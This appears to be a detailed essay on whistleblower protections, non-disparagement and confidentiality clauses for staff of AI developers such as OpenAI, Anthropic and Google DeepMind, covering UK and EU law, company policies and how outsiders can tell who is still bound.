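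The researcher's motives matter less than they once did. Lewis Silkin's summary of the current law lists "no good faith requirement", so a person with a grudge can still make a protected disclosure. A tribunal can, however, reduce their compensation for bad faith.

In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that an allegation can be a qualifying disclosure under the Employment Rights Act 1996 if it contains enough specific facts. A bare opinion such as "the release was reckless" would probably fail this test, but "managers cut six weeks of testing to two, and the model then helped testers with a weapon" would probably pass. The Act also covers drawing someone's attention to facts they already know.

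### When can someone go to the press?

A qualifying disclosure is protected only if the person makes it to a suitable recipient, and disclosures to the press must meet much stricter conditions than disclosures to an employer.

| Recipient | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| The employer | None |
| A lawyer | The person is seeking legal advice |
| A regulator or other body on an official list | The person reasonably believes that the problem is within its remit and that the information is substantially true |
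| Anyone else, including the press | The person reasonably believes the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, has one of the grounds below, and acts reasonably in all the circumstances |
| Anyone else, if the problem is "exceptionally serious" | The same as for the press, but without needing one of the grounds below |

The grounds for going to the press are:

- The person reasonably expects the employer to punish them for reporting to it or to a listed body.
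- No listed body covers the problem, and the person reasonably expects someone to conceal or destroy evidence if they tell the employer.
- The person has already reported substantially the same information to the employer or a listed body.

A researcher who warned a manager in writing before resigning could use the last ground, but would still have to show that going to the press was reasonable. A tribunal would consider how serious the danger was, whether it was continuing, who received the information, and what the company had done about the earlier warning. It would also consider whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the company owed to someone else, such as a customer. Telling a journalist that the model had failed a biological-weapons test would be much easier to defend than publishing the questions that got past its safeguards.

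The researcher might not need to warn the company first, since help with biological weapons could well be "exceptionally serious". But a tribunal would decide that only after the disclosure, so warning the company in writing first is safer. An unpaid interview is also safer than a paid memoir like Sarah Wynn-Williams's, because the company could argue that the researcher wrote a memoir for personal gain.

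Britain does not appear to have a general regulator for AI models, so a researcher may struggle to choose a listed body. The researcher only needs to reasonably believe that the danger falls within the body's remit, which leaves some room for mistakes.

An outside testing group such as METR would normally count as "anyone else". But if the employer's reporting procedure authorises staff to go to that group, the Act treats the report as one made to the employer. A developer could give its British staff a protected way to consult outside experts by naming them in its policy. OpenAI's dispute with its three safety staff concerned American employment, but such a procedure could prevent similar disputes in London.

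### Are people who have already left covered?

The Act covers former staff. Its definition of a worker includes people whose employment has ended, and its extra provisions for agency staff and some contractors refer to anyone who "works or worked" for the company.

Two British rulings have extended whistleblower protection to former employees. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a former employee can bring a claim over retaliation that happens after the job ends. In *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the disclosure itself can also come after the job ends. A researcher who resigns and reports a danger a year later should therefore be covered, though a higher court could disagree with the second ruling.

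### What does section 43J do to a lifetime clause?

Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer void to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. The section covers hiring contracts, separation agreements and settlements. A company can pay a researcher to drop a legal claim, but neither a non-disparagement clause nor a confidentiality clause can stop the researcher from reporting concerns about a biological-weapons test if the report qualifies as a protected disclosure.

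The rest of the clause remains in force. If the researcher makes ten criticisms in an interview and only one is a protected disclosure, the company can still rely on the clause against the other nine.

Section 43J also sets no penalty for writing a clause too broadly, and doesn't require the contract to mention the right to make protected disclosures. A company can leave a total ban on criticism in its contracts, even though part of the ban has no legal effect. Someone who reads only the contract wouldn't know this, and may stay silent about a danger they had a right to report.

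Section 43J leaves another gap because it cancels only contractual promises. The law on confidential information can bind people without a contract, so the company might sue under that law instead. English courts have long recognised a public-interest defence in such cases, and suing someone over a protected disclosure could itself be unlawful retaliation. I think the researcher would probably win, but they might have to pay lawyers to do so.

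### Why might a moral objection fall outside the law?

Suppose another researcher leaves Google DeepMind's London office and tells a newspaper, "Google should never have sold AI to the Pentagon, and I'm ashamed that I worked there." Readers already know about the contract. The researcher is mainly making a moral judgement about a deal that may well be lawful, and hasn't revealed a crime or a specific danger. Section 43J probably wouldn't void the lifetime clause for this statement, so the researcher would depend on Google's promise not to enforce it.

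The researcher could reply that weapons obviously endanger people. Breese reports that the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", including weapons targeting. The Act protects reports of danger to any individual, wherever in the world the danger arises. Taken literally, this could cover almost any objection to selling military technology. I doubt that a tribunal would go that far for a general objection, but the researcher could rely on the wording to argue the point.

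Specific facts would make the argument much stronger. If the researcher knew that the system had repeatedly mistaken civilians for soldiers in tests, a report of those results would resemble the one about biological weapons. The law would then protect the researcher for disclosing the test results, even if the reason for speaking was a moral objection.

Evidence of a legal breach could also help protect staff who disclose it. According to Breese, documents leaked in October 2025 indicated that Google and Amazon had agreed to use a secret code to warn Israel if authorities elsewhere ordered them to hand over its data. An employee who had disclosed that arrangement could have argued that it showed a likely breach of a legal obligation.

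Sofia Liguori's case is less clear. She accuses Google of complicity in genocide, which is an allegation of a crime as well as a moral complaint. According to Breese, Google denies that the services it provides to Israel are meant for secret military uses involving weapons or spying. A tribunal would ask what facts she disclosed and whether her belief was reasonable. It might protect some of her statements but not others, such as "I'm so disgusted by Google", which is hard to fit into any category in the Act.

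A disclosure doesn't qualify for protection if the person commits an offence by making it, and official secrets law could make it a crime to reveal details of some British defence projects. This may most restrict the staff who have the most specific evidence about a military system.

A lifetime clause can also restrict complaints that a company has abandoned its principles or lobbied against sensible laws. Google might still find it hard to get an injunction over such remarks, because the Human Rights Act 1998 requires British courts to pay particular regard to freedom of expression before restricting it. A court could be less accommodating to Google than the emergency arbitrator was to Meta, but the researcher would have to be willing to fight the case.

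### What does the Employment Rights Act 2025 change?

The Employment Rights Act 2025 makes it easier to speak about harassment and discrimination, but part of it has not yet taken effect. Since April 6, 2026, sexual harassment has been a separate category of qualifying disclosure. Previously, workers had to fit such a complaint into another category, according to the UK government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*.

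A new section, 202A, will go further by voiding terms that stop workers from talking about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. It contains no special conditions for going to the press. Thompsons' *Non-Disclosure Agreements*, a guide from a law firm that works for trade unions, explains that the section will cover non-disparagement clauses as well as confidentiality clauses.

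The rule will not apply to some agreements, which the government calls "excepted agreements". The government consulted on the conditions for these agreements between April 15 and July 8, 2026. The UK government's *Non-disclosure agreements factsheet* says the consultation would also ask whom people with such agreements could still talk to, such as a lawyer or doctor, and whether to extend the rule to agency workers and the self-employed.

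The ban is not yet in force. Only limited provisions that let the government prepare the detailed rules appear to have started. Thompsons expects the ban to begin in 2027, and Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* gives the date as September 2027. Both law firms say it will not be retrospective, so it would not cover DeepMind's existing contracts. Wynn-Williams had called for a ban that covered agreements already signed.

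Even after section 202A takes effect, it will do little for most warnings about AI. It would protect a researcher who revealed that a developer's own hiring software had rejected women because of their sex, but not one who warned that a model could assist a terrorist.

### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019. Britain left the EU before the deadline for putting the directive into national law, so it mainly matters to AI staff who work in the EU, such as those at Mistral in France. It explicitly covers people who learned of a breach in a job that has since ended. Staff have to rely on their own country's version, because member states put directives into effect through national laws.

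Article 24 of the Directive prevents employers from using any agreement, policy or condition of employment to waive or limit a whistleblower's rights. A non-disparagement clause that bans all criticism therefore can't block a report that the Directive protects.

Under Article 21, people who follow the Directive's rules do not violate any restriction on disclosing information, and are not liable for the disclosure, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal a breach. Unlike section 43J, this protection expressly extends beyond contracts to claims over defamation, copyright and trade secrets. An engineer who needed to show that a developer had skipped a required risk assessment could probably hand over the internal emails about it, but not the model's weights.

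Whistleblowers can go straight to a public authority. They can go public if they report to an authority and it doesn't take appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They don't have to wait if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little.

The Directive's main weakness is that it covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous therefore has to identify a rule that the developer has broken or undermined.

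### When did protection for AI Act reports begin?

The EU's AI Act now contains many of those rules, and its Article 87 applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. According to the law firm Kinstellar, this protection was due to start on August 2, 2026. Before then, a report about AI was protected only if it concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection or data protection.

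Shortly before that date, on July 27, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed other parts of the Act. The reason given in its preamble is delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. There is no sign that it postponed the whistleblower protection. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions later dates for high-risk systems, a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, and simpler paperwork for smaller companies. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that some parts of the Act began to apply in August while others were postponed.

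The postponement still affects whistleblowers, because nobody can report a breach of a duty that has not started. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education now begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An engineer who finds that a recruitment tool would fail the high-risk rules can't yet report a breach of those rules, though the tool may already break data protection law.

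Staff at the leading developers are in a better position. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that release the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including some risks to public safety. A former employee in Paris who knew that a company had released a model without this assessment could now report it anonymously through the reporting channel of the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Kinstellar notes that the channel accepts supporting documents and lets officials ask follow-up questions.

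A former researcher in London could also report such a breach to the AI Office, because British law covers reports of breaches of foreign law. But the office is probably not on Britain's list of approved bodies, so the researcher would have to meet the same conditions as for reporting to a newspaper.

The AI Act gives much less help to people who object to military work, since it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. A Mistral employee who objected to a defence contract would have to rely on French law instead. Since 2022, French law has also protected reports of a threat or harm to the general interest, but not disclosures of defence secrets.

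## What do the revised terms still forbid?

Revisions since 2024 have loosened limits on criticizing the company more than limits on disclosing facts about it. OpenAI says it now has non-disparagement clauses only in mutual agreements. Anthropic has promised that its clauses won't stop anyone from raising safety concerns, and Google's non-disparagement terms reportedly bind new hires only while they work there. None of the three has announced a similar change to its confidentiality clauses, so former employees usually still can't reveal what they saw inside the company.

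A company can narrow a non-disparagement clause by exempting certain listeners, certain subjects or true statements, or by setting an end date. How much criticism the clause still forbids depends on which of these limits the company adopts.

### Carve-outs for certain listeners

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns protects reports to particular recipients. The 2024 version mentioned only agencies that enforce laws. OpenAI added legislators in January 2026, which helps people who want to report a danger that isn't illegal, because an enforcement agency may have no law to enforce. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. But if a company's terms exempt only reports to officials, a person whose report is ignored still can't tell the public.

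A company can also limit the ban to criticism made to certain audiences. During the debate over Anthropic's agreements, a startup founder quoted a law firm's severance template that bans disparaging remarks to the media, industry groups, financial institutions, and the company's staff, consultants and customers. Friends and regulators aren't on the list, so the signer could complain to them. OpenAI's old clause, by contrast, covered "any third party". According to Whistleblower Network News, Piper thought a former employee could break it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was low-quality.

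The template's confidentiality clause makes an exception for disclosures "required by federal or state law". That covers answering a subpoena but not most tips to regulators, which the law rarely requires. The clause's opening words, "To the extent permitted by law", may well protect those tips anyway. But a signer without a lawyer could easily miss that, and a labour-board judge found a general statement of this kind inadequate in Meta's layoff agreements.

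### Carve-outs for subjects and true statements, and end dates

An exemption for certain subjects usually lets people discuss them with anyone, including journalists, but they must first decide whether their statement qualifies. Exemptions for illegal conduct or working conditions don't clearly cover a lawful but dangerous model release. An exemption for safety does, but people rarely complain about only one subject. Suppose a former researcher says, "They skipped the biosecurity test because the chief executive only cares about revenue." The skipped test is a safety concern, but the company could sue over the remark about the chief executive. A careful person would leave that remark out, even though the motive may be the best guide to whether the company will skip tests again.

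An exemption for true statements protects factual claims better than opinions, because nobody can prove that "the culture is reckless" the way they can prove that a test didn't happen. Even proving a fact may require internal documents, which former staff have usually had to return.

A good-faith standard gives more protection to people who make honest mistakes. OpenAI uses one in its policy, which protects people who reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The policy treats a concern as bad faith if the person raising it knows it is false or misleading. No published wording from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google exempts all true statements from a non-disparagement clause.

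An end date is the easiest limit to understand, because once it passes, people can discuss any subject with anyone. Google reportedly chose this for new hires. But it doesn't help people while they still work at the company, when their information is most current. A ban lasting two years after departure would have a similar problem, since the model that worried someone might be obsolete, or have already caused harm, before they could discuss it.

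### What has Anthropic promised?

In October 2024, three months after McCandlish's comments, Anthropic used version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to exempt safety concerns from non-disparagement clauses. The company promises not to impose such a clause on current, former or prospective staff if the clause could "impede or discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns". Any non-disparagement clause in an agreement it offers "will not preclude raising safety concerns", and people may disclose that the clause exists.

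The promise remained in the policy after a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, repeats it word for word, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2.

The word "publicly" makes Anthropic's promise broader than a right to contact regulators, because it covers a newspaper interview. "Discourage" also sets a high standard, since a clause can discourage people from saying things it doesn't forbid. For example, a clause might ban all criticism except safety concerns and charge $50,000 for each breach. Someone unsure whether their complaint counted as a safety concern would probably keep quiet. Taken literally, the promise seems to rule out that clause. But Anthropic also says what any future non-disparagement clause will exempt, so it presumably thinks an exemption is enough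 to keep the promise.

The wording fits new agreements better than old ones. A former employee could argue that Anthropic "imposes" an obligation whenever it holds someone to an old clause, but people who signed before the change must rely mainly on McCandlish's assurance. The promise also doesn't mention contractors.

The permission to disclose the clause has gaps too. It covers the clause's existence but doesn't clearly cover its terms or how much the person received for signing. It also limits only what the non-disparagement clause may forbid, so on a very literal reading, a confidentiality promise could still keep an agreement secret, as one did with the earlier agreements. Anthropic almost certainly doesn't intend that, since McCandlish told everyone they could mention their agreements regardless of any NDA. The company could remove the doubt by promising that no part of the agreement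 will prevent disclosure.

### What counts as a safety concern?

Anthropic's policy doesn't define "safety concerns". The policy is mainly about catastrophic risks, although Anthropic says it considers other risks important too. A warning that a model could help terrorists is clearly about safety, and a complaint that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice probably is too. It is much less clear whether the promise would protect someone like Sofia Liguori, who objected to military contracts on moral grounds. The promise usually wouldn't cover complaints about pay or the treatment of staff.

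OpenAI's policy has a much clearer definition, which covers any good-faith worry about harm from its technology. The examples include biased outputs, privacy violations and gaps in the launch process, so a skipped test would clearly qualify. But OpenAI uses this definition to decide how to handle complaints inside the company, not to exempt statements from a contract. Anthropic could settle many of the doubtful cases by adopting similar wording for its own promise.

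For now, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so a company official would probably be the first to decide whether a complaint was about safety. A court would look mainly at the signed agreement, so it matters a great deal whether that agreement repeats and defines the carve-out. No signed agreement appears to be public.

### Who could enforce Anthropic's promise?

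Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, and most enforcement is internal. Staff can report a breach anonymously, and the company promises to investigate and to update its board every quarter. Reporting rules that Anthropic (2026) published in March also let employees ask informally whether something breaks the policy. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could presumably read the severance templates, but has no power to release anyone from a contract.

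California probably couldn't enforce the promise through SB 53 either. That law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but where legal requirements differ from Anthropic's voluntary policy, the company addresses them in separate documents. Breaking the promise would therefore not automatically violate the law, although SB 53 also bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers.

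If Anthropic sued a former employee over a safety warning, the employee could cite the policy in their defence, arguing that they had relied on the company's public promise not to bring such a suit. That seems a strong argument, but they could only use it once the dispute had begun.

Anthropic can also change the promise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2024 Anthropic committed to publishing any new version before it took effect. The current policy allows publication on the day the new version takes effect, so former employees might get no warning.

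Anthropic has already revised more important commitments. It originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Under the 2026 policy, its specific commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing. In July 2026 Anthropic also narrowed a promise in the same list as its non-disparagement commitment. It now shares completely unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

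Anthropic announced these changes publicly and has not changed the non-disparagement wording for two years. Even so, a carve-out in a signed contract is better protection, because the company normally can't change it without the signer's consent.

### How do the terms compare with the right-to-warn letter?

In the June 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn". They asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over "risk-related concerns". Like Anthropic's promise, this would protect criticism on certain subjects, no matter who hears it. But the risks in the letter ranged from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction, so "risk-related concerns" probably covers more than "safety concerns" does. The request also clearly covers the enforcement of old agreements.

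For most people, OpenAI's current terms go further than the letter's demand, because they contain no non-disparagement clause. They may fall short for anyone with a mutual non-disparagement agreement. Google's assurance to former British staff seems to cover criticism on any subject, but it doesn't protect current employees, and the letter called for protecting them too.

The letter's most ambitious demand was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other ways of raising the concern have failed. The signatories accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets if an adequate process for raising concerns exists. None of the three companies appears to have agreed to this demand, and OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct.

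### How a confidentiality clause can undo a carve-out

An exception to a non-disparagement clause may protect people very little if the same contract has a broad confidentiality clause. Suppose the contract allows people to raise safety concerns but defines confidential information as anything non-public about the company's business. A former employee could then say that skipping safety tests is dangerous but couldn't disclose that the company had skipped one.

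If the non-disparagement clause includes the sentence "Nothing in this clause prevents you from raising safety concerns," the confidentiality clause still applies. Changing "clause" to "agreement" would exempt safety concerns from both clauses, unless another sentence withdraws the exemption.

OpenAI's policy forbids revealing trade secrets, partly on grounds of US national security. That ban probably doesn't cover, for example, the fact that managers skipped a test. The policy's examples of misconduct are broader and include any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, and taking documents outside the company's IT system "unless protected by law". An employee may therefore be free to report a concern but unsure whether they can take the evidence with them.

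Companies have a reason to define confidential information broadly. They can't list every fact that might help a competitor, and a departing employee may misjudge which details are harmless.

Anthropic's terms for the outside experts who review its risk reports show that a narrower approach is possible. These reviewers must protect confidential information, such as intellectual property, national security matters and "proprietary details such as model architecture, cost, or size". These examples are not a complete list, but most are information that a competitor or an attacker could use. Anthropic doesn't otherwise restrict what reviewers publish, and they may criticise its conduct during the review. On similar terms, a former employee could probably reveal that the company had skipped a test, but not the test's questions. There is no public sign that Anthropic offers its former employees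 such terms.

### What is a release worth in law?

The safest way to free people from a clause they have already signed is a signed amendment, in which the company and the former employee both agree to new wording. Beth Barnes's agreement with OpenAI allowed changes only in this form. An amendment can remove the non-disparagement and concealment clauses together, and it still binds the company if its leadership changes. However, every former employee has to sign one, and the company could use the occasion to ask for something new. When OpenAI announced that it was releasing former employees from terms they had signed, one forum reader worried that people would have to sign another agreement to get out of the old one, but there is no sign that this happened.

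A release by letter is almost as good, at least in California, where the Civil Code lets a written release end an obligation even if the person released gives nothing new in return. That should resolve much of Barnes's worry about the missing second signature, because the company is only giving up its own right. English law is stricter, and a company normally needs a deed, a formal document that is binding without payment, to give up a contractual right for nothing. If Google wanted to free its British staff beyond doubt, it could send each of them a deed.

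The letter also has to name the right clauses. Some of OpenAI's letters covered the promises not to disparage the company or solicit its staff or customers, but left out the concealment clause.

A public announcement gives a former employee weaker protection than a personal letter. Quartz quoted OpenAI as saying "we'll release former employees from existing nondisparagement obligations", which reads as a promise to act later. One forum reader argued that OpenAI had freed people just by making the announcement, while another asked whether it was legally binding. A court would probably hold the company to its word, but the announcement excluded mutual agreements, so a former employee might have to show that their agreement was not mutual.

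A release granted on request has the same legal force as any other written release, but the person remains bound until the company grants it.

### Can people rely on a promise not to enforce?

A non-enforcement promise is the weakest of these methods because the clause stays in the contract. It is weaker still if the company says only that it "does not intend to enforce" the clause, as OpenAI told Barnes, rather than that it "will not" enforce it.

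Former employees could still raise two main defenses. They could argue waiver, meaning that the company knowingly gave up its right, or they could argue that they reasonably relied on the company's promise, in which case a court may stop the company from breaking it. But a company can sometimes withdraw a waiver for the future, and in England it can often restore its rights by giving reasonable notice.

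If a former DeepMind researcher criticises Google in 2027, relying on its assurance, and Google withdraws the assurance in 2030, the researcher would have a good defence for the 2027 criticism, but perhaps not for an interview in 2031. Liguori gave her first interviews in October 2026, before Google's assurance, so she can't claim to have relied on it in them. She would have to argue that Google had since waived its right to sue over those interviews.

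New managers can't revive an obligation that a valid release has ended, but they might read an informal assurance more narrowly than the executive who gave it. Similarly, a company that buys an AI developer normally takes over its contracts and any releases, but it might dispute whether an old statement to staff still limits what it can enforce.

These differences matter most when someone receives a legal threat. A person with a release can reply with a copy of the release letter, but a person with only an assurance may have to prove what an executive said at a meeting and that it applied to them. They might have little time to do this. Meta, for example, got its emergency order against Sarah Wynn-Williams within five days. Breese puts the market value of Google's parent company at around $3.5 trillion, and few former employees could afford to fight a company that size, even with a good chance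 of winning.

### Four statements under each type of wording

The table covers four statements a former employee might want to make, all in public except the report to a regulator. Nobody outside the company knows about the skipped test, and skipping it broke no law. Unless noted, the agreement also has a concealment clause. The answers are based only on the contract, although the law would override some of them. The last row covers a confidentiality clause by itself, and the other rows leave that clause out.

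| Wording | "The culture is reckless" | "They skipped the biosecurity test" | The same fact, told to a regulator | "I signed a non-disparagement agreement" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans all criticism | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Exempts reports to regulators | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| Exempts illegal conduct | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Exempts working conditions | Unclear | Probably forbids | Probably forbids | Forbids |
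| Exempts true statements | Unclear | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Exempts safety concerns and mention of the clause, as Anthropic promises | Probably permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Ends when employment does, as Google reportedly offers new hires | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits only if the concealment clause ends too |
| Confidentiality clause, with no non-disparagement clause | Probably permits | Forbids | Forbids, unless it exempts regulators | Forbids, unless the company lifts the concealment clause |

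Most people who leave an AI developer have probably signed a confidentiality clause, so the last row applies to them as well as any other that fits their terms. If two rows give different answers, the stricter one applies. Someone with Anthropic's carve-out and a broad confidentiality clause could call the culture reckless but couldn't publicly cite the skipped test, which is their best evidence. The company could then dismiss the criticism as vague.

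An exception for reports to regulators would help more if it applied to the whole agreement and covered dangers that break no law as well as illegal acts. The former employee could then report the skipped test without working out whether a statute overrides the contract. To tell the public, they would also need a confidentiality clause that protects the test's technical details but not the fact that managers skipped it.

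## How can outsiders tell who is still bound?

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular person is still bound by a non-disparagement clause. If the agreement also has a concealment clause, people who signed it can't say so, and people who never signed it rarely think to mention that. Outsiders have to infer who is still bound from the few former employees who say they are free, the silence of the rest, and any documents that become public.

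Outsiders can tell who is still bound more easily at some companies than at others. Since July 2024, anyone who signed Anthropic's agreement has been free to say so, so a journalist can ask. At OpenAI, some of the release letters left the concealment clause in force. It is unclear whether Google's British contracts contain such a clause, though Sofia Liguori told the BBC about her restriction.

### The canaries project

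By June 1, 2024, about a week after OpenAI wrote to its former staff, some LessWrong users had compiled an incomplete list of people who had left the company. Their post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, invited anyone on the list who was free of the non-disparagement clause to say so in the comments or by email.

The name comes from warrant canaries. Some American companies state on their websites that they have never received a secret government order to hand over customers' data. If a company receives one, it can take the statement down, and readers can infer that it received an order without the company disclosing it.

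OpenAI's former staff had posted no such statements before they signed, so the project relied on people who were free to speak. One of its organisers gave the example that if Bob and Joe both say OpenAI has released them, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous.

A commenter pointed out a weakness in the comparison with warrant canaries. These work partly because the US government finds it much harder to compel false statements than to compel silence, but a private contract might be able to do both. In theory, a company could make departing staff promise to say that they had signed nothing. A court might well refuse to enforce that promise, and there is no sign that any AI developer has tried it.

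The post singled out former employees who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise on AI policy, including Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. The organisers thought it would be hard to trust people to evaluate or regulate OpenAI if they were legally barred from criticising it.

The organisers soon had to correct this part of the post. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service said they had never signed. Beth Barnes had signed, but OpenAI had recently released her from the non-disparagement clause. The organisers removed all four names, which left five. They had also assumed that former board members signed similar agreements, but Holden Karnofsky, a former board member, confirmed that he had not.

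These corrections were probably the project's most useful result, because they replaced a guess about each person with an answer. They also show that having worked at OpenAI was a poor guide to whether someone was bound. But anyone still bound by the concealment clause couldn't have asked for a correction, so the people who came forward were unrepresentative, and we can't conclude that four-ninths of former staff were free.

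### How much does silence show?

How much outsiders can learn from a former employee's silence depends on how many of the people who are free to speak would say so. Suppose 100 people have left a company, and 50 of them are bound by a promise they can't mention. If only five of the other 50 say they are free, 95 people stay silent, and 50 of those are bound. A silent person then has about a 53% chance of being bound, up from 50% before anyone spoke, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the silence.

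Now suppose it is normal to announce that you are free, and 80% of the free people do. Then 40 people speak up and 60 stay silent, including the 50 who are bound. The chance that a silent person is bound rises to about 83%.

If *b* is the share of former employees who are bound and *d* is the share of free former employees who say so publicly, the chance that a silent one is bound is *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)). This assumes that nobody who is bound claims to be free. The table gives the result for several combinations of *b* and *d*, all of them invented.

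| Share of leavers who are bound | 10% of free leavers say so | 50% say so | 80% say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 18% | 36% |
| 50% | 53% | 67% | 83% |
| 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

A list of declarations is therefore most useful where declaring is normal and outsiders have little idea how many people signed. If they already know that nearly everyone signed, they learn very little from someone's silence. Labour-board records show that 96% of the staff Meta laid off in 2022 and 2023 accepted its severance agreement, so an outsider could safely assume that any one of them had signed.

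Outsiders couldn't tell from the OpenAI list how many people had been released, because they didn't know what share of those released had announced it. Only five people had publicly reported a release, out of more than 500 who might have signed. Five reports could mean that OpenAI had kept its promise to all 500 and 1% of them announced it, or that it had mostly broken its promise, releasing only 50, and 10% of them announced it.

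OpenAI later released all of Kelsey Piper's half a dozen sources, which is better evidence. If OpenAI had released only half of the people who signed, the chance that six signers picked at random would all have been released is about 1.6%. If it had released 90%, the chance is about 53%. Piper's sources weren't a random sample, but their reports make it unlikely that OpenAI withheld half of the releases. They don't rule out that one signer in ten is still bound.

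### Would free people have spoken up?

Much of the argument in the comments was about what share of the people who were not bound would say so. One of the organisers expected a high share among people in policy and evaluation jobs. The organiser thought a promise not to criticise OpenAI was "clearly disqualifying" for most of those roles, so anyone free of it would surely want to make that known.

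Jacob Hilton, whom OpenAI had released, gave several reasons to expect few people to announce their release. Some were still deciding what to say, or worried that OpenAI had other ways to retaliate. Most didn't want to associate themselves publicly with a controversy. Many had never wanted to criticise their former employer, so the release made little difference to them. Piper also wasn't surprised that most people said nothing, and guessed that OpenAI had released everyone the post singled out, if they had ever signed.

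Hilton and Piper seem to be right about ordinary former staff. Their view is harder to judge for people in policy jobs, who have more reason to clear up doubts about their independence but also more reason to avoid a public argument about a company they may have to assess. Barnes described two similar pressures unrelated to exit paperwork. AI companies can become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues, and many researchers would rather be seen as neutral experts than as campaigners.

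Open criticism of a company is some evidence that a person is not bound, but it isn't conclusive. One commenter, who had worked with Irving, argued that his tweets about OpenAI during its board crisis showed that he was willing to disparage it. Another replied that he might have been taking care to stay just within the limits of an agreement. Irving turned out never to have signed one, but Liguori later criticised Google while apparently still bound, which showed that the reply was reasonable.

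Other commenters disagreed about whether taking a policy job without disclosing such an agreement was a serious breach of trust. One wanted evidence that the agreement had changed what a particular person said. An example would be someone who had to give a judgement about OpenAI, said something bland, and later turned out to have known something bad that only the non-disparagement clause had stopped them from saying.

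That standard is fair for accusing an individual, but almost no case could meet it. Most of what a former employee knows about a company's failings is also confidential, so an ordinary NDA would explain the same bland statement. Failing to find such cases would therefore be very weak evidence that the clause rarely kept people quiet.

### Better ways to ask

An employer can learn more by asking everyone it hires whether they are still bound than by checking a public list. One commenter suggested that people entering independent leadership positions should have to declare any conflicts of interest, including legal obligations to a former employer. If a testing group asked every applicant, nearly all those who weren't bound would answer, so a refusal would be strong evidence that the applicant was. But an applicant whose agreement forbids revealing that it exists would have to lie, break the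 agreement or risk losing the job. AI companies could spare applicants that choice by letting people disclose their agreements, as Anthropic now does.

The answers also have to be specific, because someone who says only "OpenAI released me" may still have a duty of confidentiality or be bound by a promise to a different company. A former OpenAI employee who left before any of their equity vested wrote in the comments that they were not under a non-disparagement agreement, "nor have I ever been", but that they did have a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Google's parent company. This answer is unusually helpful because it covers the past as well as the present and mentions another employer.

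People can also be wrong about their own contracts. Another commenter sensibly qualified their denial, writing that they had "never to my knowledge" made such an agreement. Some DeepMind staff in London apparently didn't realise they had a lifetime clause until colleagues' resignations prompted them to check.

In the invented company described earlier, half of the leavers are bound and 80% of the free ones say they are free. Suppose 20% of the bound ones also say they are free because they have forgotten what they signed. Of every 100 leavers, 50 would then say they are free, and ten of those would be honestly mistaken. Someone who has reread the contract or can produce a release letter therefore deserves more confidence than someone speaking from memory.

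Barnes liked another idea, from Paul Christiano, that doesn't require outsiders to know who is bound. A company would mark certain public statements as open to correction, and its employees could anonymously add public caveats or contradictions. Barnes thought this would suit a promise to pause development at a particular level of capability. It would tell the public more about that promise than a list of former employees could. However, the company would have to agree to it, and managers of a small team might guess who had written a correction.

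### Scorecards and published policies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares nine developers on 37 indicators. Three of these cover whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. Seven outside reviewers grade the companies, relying largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, according to Axios. They are therefore unlikely to discover a non-disparagement agreement that its signatories have kept secret.

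In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic got a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. The other five got a D− or lower. These grades also reflect each company's structure and mission, and reviewers could choose how much weight to give each indicator, so a better grade doesn't necessarily mean milder exit terms.

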